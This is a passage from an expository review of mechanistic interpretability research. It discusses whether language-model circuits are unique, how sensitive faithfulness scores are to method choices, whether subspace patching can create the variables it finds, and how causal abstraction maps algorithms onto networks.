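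*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple case in which the smallest circuits are misleading. A network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Circuit A, which consists of node A alone, reproduces the output perfectly, and so does circuit B. Each has only one node, so size can't decide between them. But the candidates respond differently when an experimenter sets a node to 0:

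| Intervention | Full network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Both nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network in every row. The one-node circuits don't show that the network has a spare route, which is an important part of how it works. Here a more demanding test restores a unique answer, which isn't the smallest circuit.

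### Two circuits with 4 per cent in common

Language models are too large for this kind of enumeration, but researchers can still look for counterexamples to uniqueness. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that do the same task with as few shared connections as possible. They worked mostly with GPT-2, which they describe as a graph with about 32,500 connections. Their program gives each connection a score for whether to keep it and adjusts the scores to reduce a total penalty:

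penalty = task error + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap

The incompleteness term is large if the rest of the network can do the task without the circuit. The overlap term, which Chen and colleagues added to an existing method, grows with the number of connections the circuit shares with an earlier one. The λs weight the terms. To test a circuit, Chen and colleagues set every connection outside it to zero.

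On the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1 to 11.0 per cent.

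Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task and that all of them are active when it runs normally. One of their results makes this redundancy hard to accept. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance level, even though 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should have been able to use it. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 connections they share, or perhaps the second works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

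They then ran the search 20 times. The resulting circuits used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But those 11 connections alone still got more than 90 per cent of the sentences right, which suggests that they matter a good deal.

Chen and colleagues found that three of these 11 connections reached 86.7 per cent by themselves. The three run from the input to the first block of neurons, then to one attention head in a late layer, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had listed this head among those that lower the score of a name they attend to. With all its other connections at zero, the head has no information about which positions to attend to, so it presumably attends to all of them equally. John occurs twice in the sentence and Mary once, so the head would lower John's score more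 and leave Mary ahead. If this is right, the three connections do the task by a shortcut, and we can learn little from them about how the intact model does it.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. If the connections worked only as a chain, removing one would break it just as removing two would, so they must also contribute outside the chain.

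When the researchers excluded all three connections from the search, they could no longer find an accurate circuit for the whole task. They could still find one for each of two sentence types, which differ in whether the right name comes first or second. But splitting the sentences this way makes the task much easier, because a circuit that always picks the first name will get every sentence of one type right without identifying an indirect object.

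Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each connection adds a small amount to the scores of the possible answers. A hundred connections have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, so many subsets with little in common will add up to almost the same total. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, small differences in the total won't change the output. This makes it plausible that many subsets give the right answer, but it doesn't imply that the model has a separate algorithm for each.

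The number of circuits also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used another method, Edge Pruning, and first required each circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Across repeated runs on the indirect object task, the two least similar circuits shared 34 per cent of their connections. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the two least similar shared 6.4 per cent.

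### Backup components

Chen and colleagues distinguish their circuits from backup components, which become active only when something else fails. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads become active once the name movers are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect more broadly by ablating individual attention heads in the language model Pythia-1B on a million words and word pieces of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, other components compensated for the loss, but seldom completely.

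Ablating heads one at a time tends to miss such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers ranked 141 heads twice, first by the effect of ablating each one alone, then by how much that effect grew once the three main name movers had been ablated. A known backup had a 60 per cent chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head in the first ranking and a 94 per cent chance in the second. Two researchers could therefore report their results correctly and still disagree about the circuit, because ablating heads one at a time could leave out backups that ablating them in combination would include.

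### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

In a small enough part of a language model, researchers can test every subset of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) builds on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A large model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how many of the 18 neurons were necessary and whether others could do the same job. A group of 12 neurons has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz chose groups of that size in smaller models and tested every subset.

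In the first experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Yavuz selected 12 neurons based on the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing the whole group reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons left the lead unchanged. In eight of the ten questions, at least two non-overlapping subsets of the group each produced half of its effect. This looks like the kind of redundancy Chen and colleagues describe.

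Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the ones they had on other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same across questions, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by about 0.1. Setting them to zero therefore removed a constant that the rest of the model relies on, not information about a particular capital. The group had passed a comparison with random neurons and had a similar effect on new questions, but there was no sign that it carried the answer.

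The second experiment used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model rank the intermediate answer (here, Simba) above the final one. Doing the same with random neurons never had this effect. The chosen neurons had much weaker effects on other questions, so they were more specific than those in the first experiment. Part of their effect was still disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also cut the right answer's lead by about 85 to 90 per cent.

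The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In some cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each sufficient. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Such pairs were much more common when the right answer had a small lead (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

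The neurons' effects roughly add up, which may explain this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by one point. If the lead is just under five points, any five neurons can overturn it, and many pairs of five-neuron sets have no neuron in common. If the lead is just under eight points, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Whether the explanation looks unique would then depend on how close the model was to changing its answer, and the alternatives would all be parts of one cumulative effect.

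### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Chen and Yavuz both show that different sets of components can be sufficient for the same output, but neither shows that the sets run different algorithms. Bayat Makou and colleagues directly tested whether the 75 copying circuits they extracted from five Pythia models run different algorithms. Jingcheng Niu, one of the researchers on that study, also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

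In their task, a model sees five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. All the words in a sequence are about equally common, and the researchers tested five conditions: four levels of word frequency and a mixture. They ran a standard circuit discovery method three times per condition, each time on new sequences, which gave 15 circuits per model. The method works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose removal hardly changes the result.

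In the largest model, two circuits from different conditions shared an average of 37 per cent of their connections, compared with 38 per cent for two circuits from the same condition. Almost all of the variation therefore came from repeating the search. If two connections can each do the same job, the method drops one and keeps the other, and a small difference in the data can decide which one it keeps.

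The researchers then tested whether the connections found for only one condition, such as rare words, do something that only that condition requires. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those specific to one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was between 81 and 97 per cent of the gain on that condition. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

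They also copied the full model's internal state from a run on words of one frequency into a run on words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time. It made practically no difference whether the two runs used equally common words. This result doesn't depend on any extracted circuit, so it is probably the best evidence that the models copy rare and common words in the same way.

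However, the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer groups reached 92 per cent accuracy on common words, but those from the two more common groups reached only 72 per cent on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of what the others used. On a second task, choosing the right verb form after a singular or plural noun, circuits again transferred well, but the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better.

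A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. The researchers then ran the same procedure on the six models in which ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on blocks of neurons. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 per cent of their connections from run to run, while circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct, although mechanisms in a large pretrained model might overlap more.

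Bayat Makou and colleagues think earlier work missed the variation between circuits partly because of how it tested them. Many studies use a "source-level" test, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This test includes connections that the discovery method rejected, so two different circuits can both look faithful because the test restores what each of them lacks. An "edge-level" test keeps only the selected connections. When the researchers tested the connections common to all five conditions, the source-level test gave higher accuracy in every model, by 22 points in the smallest and 85 in the largest.

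They distinguish three reasons why circuits for one task might differ. The search may be unstable, several subsets of connections may be equally good, or the model itself may have several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two, and they say it is consistent with the third but doesn't establish it. Chen and colleagues claim that the model uses several mechanisms, but they would need more than circuits that succeed in isolation to show it.

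A simpler explanation for the apparent conflict over a shared core is that Chen and colleagues counted only connections that appeared in all 20 circuits. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered just 14 per cent of a full circuit's accuracy, but connections that appeared in at least three recovered practically all of it. If a model can use any of several connections for one step, no single one has to appear every time, so there can be almost no connections common to every circuit even when most circuits share a great deal.

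### When a circuit fails on its own task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found that examples of a single task can depend on different mechanisms, and that the usual methods hide this by returning one circuit for all of them. Their conclusion seems opposed to that of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

They began with pairs of different tasks, such as addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The researchers then mixed the two sets of examples and extracted a single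 circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the entity-binding circuit's 0.60. Most of its connections came from one or the other of the separate circuits. A faithful circuit can therefore contain two mechanisms that can't be detected from its score.

Next, they made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. An indirect object sentence might have three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. In three models, they extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth item.

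The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction are harder to interpret. A circuit for three people may contain everything needed for two, plus an extra step. In that case, the smaller circuit is incomplete and the two mechanisms don't conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar imbalance between rare and common words and attributed it to the size of the circuits.

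The two studies changed different things. Making a word rarer doesn't change the steps needed to copy it, but adding a third person or asking for the eighth item may well change them. The results agree where the tasks are alike. One of Rai and colleagues' four tasks, sequence completion, also requires a model to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. The failures in both directions came from indirect objects and entity binding.

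The two studies also scored transfer differently. Rai and colleagues counted a failure whenever a circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the sizes of two gains in accuracy. They too found a small advantage for the original condition, about two percentage points, in all five models, but gave it little weight because it nearly disappeared when they set the connections outside the circuit to zero. When they used averages instead of zeros, the advantage was larger in the three largest models, at about five to seven points, but was not statistically significant in any model. A yes-or-no rule might have recorded some of these differences as failures. The studies also used different methods to find circuits, and two of Rai and colleagues' models had seven or eight billion parameters, several times as many as the largest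 Pythia model in the other study.

The choice of component also affects transfer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons are similar from one example of a task to the next. But ablating an unrelated task's circuit harms a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit, because most of these circuits contain the same blocks. Large components can therefore make two mechanisms look like one. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between its examples, which can make one mechanism look like many.

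Other circuits may not be as interchangeable as the copying ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied the settings of the analysis, reports that its circuits could not replace one another. A researcher who finds two circuits for one task therefore can't assume that they are competing explanations or that they are equivalent. Testing each circuit on the other's examples can help, but Rai and colleagues' one-way results are ambiguous without another experiment. If the three-person circuit contains the two-person mechanism plus an extra step, ablating only the extra connections should impair performance on the three-person sentences but not on the two-person ones.

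## Does a faithfulness score settle the dispute?

Researchers have found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends a good deal on how they measure it, as well as on the circuit itself. This is a problem when two researchers find different circuits for one task, because keeping the circuit with the higher score works only if the score depends mainly on the circuit. Automated search methods rely on the same comparison each time they decide whether to keep a connection.

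### How researchers compute the score

To compare an isolated circuit with the intact network, researchers need some measure of the output, m, such as the margin by which the right name leads the wrong one. Wang and colleagues got their 87 per cent by dividing the circuit's margin by the full network's. Other studies first subtract whatever the network still manages when everything is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version:

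faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

A circuit that matches the network scores 1. The paper also runs the test in reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. If the circuit is complete, the score should be about 0, because nothing outside the circuit can perform the task.

People often write faithfulness scores as percentages, but the scores can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 (348%) for one circuit and 0.07 (7%) for another.

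Researchers make several choices when they compute and interpret a faithfulness score. They can replace the ablated activations with zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt, and they have to decide which other prompts to use. They can ablate whole components or single connections, a choice that changed accuracy by up to 85 points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits. They also choose the output measure and the score a circuit must reach to count as an explanation.

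These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that a network completes the Mary and John sentence with only two components. The first identifies who receives the drink and adds 3 points to "Mary". The second adds 4 points to every name, whatever the sentence is about. Circuit A contains only the first component, and circuit B contains only the second.

| Output measured | Ablation | Nothing kept | Whole network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Faithfulness of A | Faithfulness of B |
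|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of "Mary" over "the" | Zero | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 57% |
| Lead of "Mary" over "the" | Average | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Lead of "Mary" over "John" | Zero | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Circuit B has the better faithfulness score in the first row, but changing either the ablation or the output measure puts A ahead. The component that favours names does the same thing in every sentence, so replacing its activation with an average leaves it working. None of the three rows is wrong, but the first tests what makes the network say "Mary" rather than an ordinary word, while the other two test what makes it say "Mary" given that the next word is a name.

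### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed early on that this happens with published circuits. They compared the testing methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Then they retested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues described that circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections at the word positions the circuit specifies, the test closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Scores were lower when they ablated at every position, and also when they took replacement activations from single prompts instead of averages. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average and was higher for sentences that mention the repeated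 name first.

The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins over all sentences and then divided. If we divide for each sentence and then average, the score is much higher, because in some sentences the full network barely prefers either name. If its margin is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that sentence scores 10,000 per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats such extreme values as an artefact of the metric, not a sign of a bad circuit. That seems right, but it doesn't account for all the variation Miller and colleagues found. Scores for the middle half of the sentences still spanned as much as 50 points, so a circuit that matches the network on average may match it poorly on many sentences.

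Differences in method can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position, which is the same for every text. The circuit must include this connection if researchers set it to zero, because that destroys the information, but can omit it if they copy its activation from another text, because that changes nothing. Three search methods had seemed to fail on this network because they copied activations, while the circuit they were judged against assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same method for both, all three found the circuit perfectly.

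They conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. On this view, two researchers who disagree about the position connection may both be right, because only one of them is asking how the network tracks its position in the text.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on one procedure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size would then at least get the higher score. The study measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's probabilities matched the intact model's on 100 prompts. It measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on 100 other prompts, in most tasks by counting how often the circuit and the model gave the same answer.

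The two measures often disagreed. Among circuits from four automated search methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the other prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping connections in and out of published ones. For a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a later year, they counted correct completions instead of matching answers. The circuit with the better faithfulness score was less accurate than its rival in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. Where this happened with zeros, the circuit's accuracy was on average about 26 percentage points lower than its rival's.

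Geng and colleagues blame the way ablation changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replaced signals rather than because it resembles what the model normally does. They chose 100 pairs for which the wrong preference had persisted, and when they restored some of the intact model's signals, the preference reversed in 96. This is good evidence for their explanation in those cases, but because they selected the pairs, it doesn't show how many of the other reversals have the same cause.

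Geng and colleagues decide which circuit is "worse" by its answers under ablation with activations from other prompts, which is itself a kind of faithfulness test. The jump from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent therefore partly measures disagreement between two ablations. Stronger evidence comes from their tests on small networks with known mechanisms, where some incorrect circuits scored higher than the true one while reproducing much less of the network's behaviour.

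### 15,840 analyses of one model

These studies mostly vary one or two choices at a time, but Ajay Pravin Mahale varied seven together in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how the systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of the same system.

Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. The seven choices were the search objective, the type of ablation, the altered prompts, the metric, the threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running it. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. A fixed program then turned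 each circuit into a standard statement about where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Two settings picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, reduced this to 59.4 per cent, while fixing the ablation reduced it only to 70.1 per cent. The most common statement (41.1 per cent of the total) was that the circuit is distributed and lies mostly in early layers. The next most common (28.5 per cent) was that it is sparse and lies mostly in late layers.

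These two statements may sometimes be compatible, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which the totals imply was the early, distributed one. Another 2,492 circuits had only ten connections. A ten-connection circuit near the output could be the last stage of a much larger circuit that lies mostly in early layers, in which case both statements would be true of the same mechanism.

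To separate location from size, Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. These circuits still disagreed about the layers in 27.1 per cent of pairs. This is a fairer estimate of real disagreement than 73.2 per cent, but the average includes the largest circuits, which never disagreed. For circuits of 10 to 2,000 connections, with the size label left in the statement, the rate was between 34 and 58 per cent at every size.

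Discovered circuits disagreed about the layers in 27.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits of matching sizes, so the search methods do seem to do better than chance. The advantage comes from the smaller circuits. Random circuits with about 500 connections or more involve nearly every component, so they nearly always lead to the same statement.

Mahale also addresses Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that different-looking circuits can be interchangeable. If the circuits Mahale tested were interchangeable, they should get the same sentences right. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.015. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems, because the smallest circuits were right only about 51 per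 cent of the time, little better than guessing between two names. Two circuits whose answers are effectively random will not agree beyond chance, however the model works.

Such poor circuits probably survived because of how the thresholds worked. Almost all settings passed on comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, but 78 per cent failed on sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do alone. As a result, more than half of the surviving circuits had passed on comprehensiveness and none of the other three metrics. Overall, 52.3 per cent of settings were rejected, so a different threshold rule might have given quite different rates.

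The study covers one model and one task, and its options come from a single software library. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m. Given the results so far, an analyst who reports a circuit from one reasonable set of choices can't assume that another reasonable set would lead to the same description.

### Can a patch create the variable it finds?

Researchers also look for variables inside a component, and they have disagreed about what a successful intervention there proves. A component's activation is a list of numbers, and a network may store a variable as a weighted combination of them, called a direction. In subspace patching, researchers copy only the part of the activation that lies along one direction, or a few, from another run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction by adjusting the weights in the combination until patching along it changes the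 output as a proposed algorithm predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that this method can find directions that the network doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input, x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first is "disconnected", because it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is "dormant", because it could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch a run with input 1 from a run with input 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction stored the input, but the third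 unit still holds 1. The patch changed the output by using the variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object task, certain heads send the name movers a signal about which of the two positions to avoid. A block of neurons between them, in layer 8, contributes little to the task. Patching the whole block increased the model's preference for the right name by 8 per cent, but patching a direction that DAS found in the block reduced this preference by 46.7 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream at the same layer passed a similar test, with the reduction falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, and they accept that direction as faithful. They could also find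 an effective direction in the block of neurons after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that training had not created the one they first found there.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". (This is not the Wu of the group-network study.) They argued that the third unit of the toy network would also fail a test that removes the disconnected part. They split that unit's direction into a disconnected part and a remainder, and calculated that patching with the remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

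This calculation depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line containing the remainder, which amounts to rescaling the remainder to length one. The output is then 5 and the third unit passes. But the suspicious direction also gives 5 this way, because the toy network has a single output and every remainder lies on the same line. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't pick out the faithful direction in the toy network, though not quite for the reason they give. The block in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so this objection is weaker there.

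Wu and colleagues also objected that the GPT-2 search had failed to find anything, because the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. But the model's preference for the right name can shrink by half without changing its answer, for example if that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size still matters because several components usually contribute to the same task, and three such shifts together would change the answer. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, they got almost the same figures, with 4 per cent of answers changed by intervening in the block of neurons and 70 per cent by intervening in the residual stream.

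The two sides therefore agreed on most of the measurements but disagreed about what makes an explanation correct. Makelov and colleagues think an explanation should identify the path that information takes when nobody intervenes. They admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that their results would also fit a block with two active directions that cancel each other out. They consider such a block unlikely, partly because of the experiment with random weights. Wu and colleagues think an explanation is correct to the extent that the network and the proposed algorithm respond alike to a chosen set of interventions. By that standard, a pathway that works only under intervention is a discovery about the network rather than an illusion.

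Each standard suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to control a model can use any direction that reliably changes its output. Someone who wants to know why it answered "Mary" on a particular occasion needs the path it used then, because a path that was dormant at the time doesn't explain the answer. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They show that common interventions often push a network into states it doesn't normally enter. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the difference activates a hidden pathway. How much the difference matters also depends on what the researcher claims.

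*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each learned direction with a patch that copies the entire state at the same place and involves no learning. Part of a state can have more effect than the whole when the rest of the state pushes the output the other way. In a small model that judges film reviews, a direction learned by DAS moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only this objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared in tests on fourteen models. The excess came mainly from the training method, so a larger effect is not by itself better evidence.

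This comparison doesn't settle the older dispute. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than its whole block, but the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7 against 123.6 per cent). In the toy network, the suspicious direction has the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would miss it. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that they measure the size of an effect, not whether the direction carries the variable. Researchers now have a good way to detect exaggerated effects but still have no agreed test for dormant pathways.

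### Important for the task, or for every task?

A circuit can also pass a fair test of its importance without telling us much about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani proposed two further requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of the task. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

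They tested both on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models. For each example, they selected the most important 10% of the model's parts. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of its examples. To measure a circuit's specificity, they removed it, recorded the fall in accuracy, and subtracted the average fall from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

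The task's circuit typically covered 89 per cent of what mattered in a single example when the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. Removing it usually did more damage than removing the same number of random parts of the same type, so these circuits are important by the usual standard. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 5.4 points with a second method of selecting parts.

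The pattern reversed when the parts were individual neurons. Removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing the others, depending on the method, but the circuit covered only about 4 per cent of what mattered in a typical example. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects, however, had no effect on accuracy.

In one model, Li and Subramani looked at the 17 components that all six circuits shared. Fourteen were blocks of neurons and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. These look like general-purpose parts, so the fact that removing them spoils addition doesn't show that they are specific to addition. For most tasks, even removing the components that belonged to one circuit and not another did as much damage to other tasks as to the circuit's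 own. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Earlier researchers found that related tasks use many of the same heads and inferred that the tasks share an algorithm. That inference is weak if unrelated tasks also share most of their components. Li and Subramani point out that sharing may still be real and useful, since a model that reuses general operations might handle new problems better. It would then be worth explaining the shared components in their own right, rather than as the circuit for addition or for identifying indirect objects.

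The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits selected by the two methods for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits selected by one of those methods for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### What a score can rule out

A low faithfulness score can refute a claim if the claim includes the test conditions. Suppose a researcher claims that 26 heads are enough to choose the right name when every other head is held at its average over similar sentences. If the 26 heads fail under those conditions, the claim is false. But they may still help choose the name in the intact model, because the averaging may have removed inputs they normally use.

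Researchers can rule out more explanations by making comparisons. If removing a circuit does no more damage than removing random parts of the same kind, the damage is no evidence for that circuit. If removing another task's circuit does just as much damage, researchers can't present the first circuit as the mechanism for its own task. If changing the state along a learned direction has a large effect at a location where copying the whole state has none, the effect isn't evidence that the network uses that location.

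A high faithfulness score shows only that the chosen components can produce the behaviour under one particular replacement of everything else. It can't rule out that another set would do as well, or show what the components compute. The counting and lookup accounts of the weekday network, for example, would get the same score. Compact proofs are a stricter test of what the components compute, because the details of the proposed algorithm affect how much accuracy a researcher can guarantee.

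Two researchers with rival circuits can therefore use faithfulness to rule out one circuit only if they first agree on the prompts, the replacement values and the measure of success. If both circuits pass, a slightly higher score is a poor reason to prefer one, since the other could score higher under an equally defensible ablation.

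## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

A faithfulness score doesn't show what a circuit's components compute. Interchange interventions are a stricter test, but researchers must first choose which part of the network's activity represents each of the algorithm's variables, and the result depends on how flexible a mapping they allow.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Suppose a small network takes three whole numbers, a, b and c, and returns (a + b) × c. It has two hidden units and one output:

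h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a + b − c

output = (h₁² − h₂²) / 4

For the input (1, 2, 4), the hidden units are 7 and −1, and the output is (49 − 1) / 4 = 12.

One algorithm for this task finds the sum S = a + b and then multiplies it by c. To test whether the network works this way, we can take (1, 2, 4) as the base and (3, 2, 1) as the source. S is 3 in the base and 5 in the source, so if we replace the base's S with the source's, the algorithm outputs 5 × 4 = 20. Copying a single hidden unit from the source run into the base run doesn't give 20, since copying h₁ gives 8.75 and copying h₂ gives 8.25. But (h₁ + h₂) / 2 equals S, and (h₁ − h₂) / 2 equals c, so we can write the base as (S, c) = (3, 4) and the source as (5, 1). Replacing S in the base gives (5, 4), which corresponds to h₁ = 9 and h₂ = 1, and the network then outputs (81 − 1) / 4 = 20.

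The translation we used is an alignment map, and the quantities it produces are latent variables. The map has to be reversible, so that we can get back to hidden units after a swap. Causal abstraction is the relation we were testing for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two functions. One, τ, translates each complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates each intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

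τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

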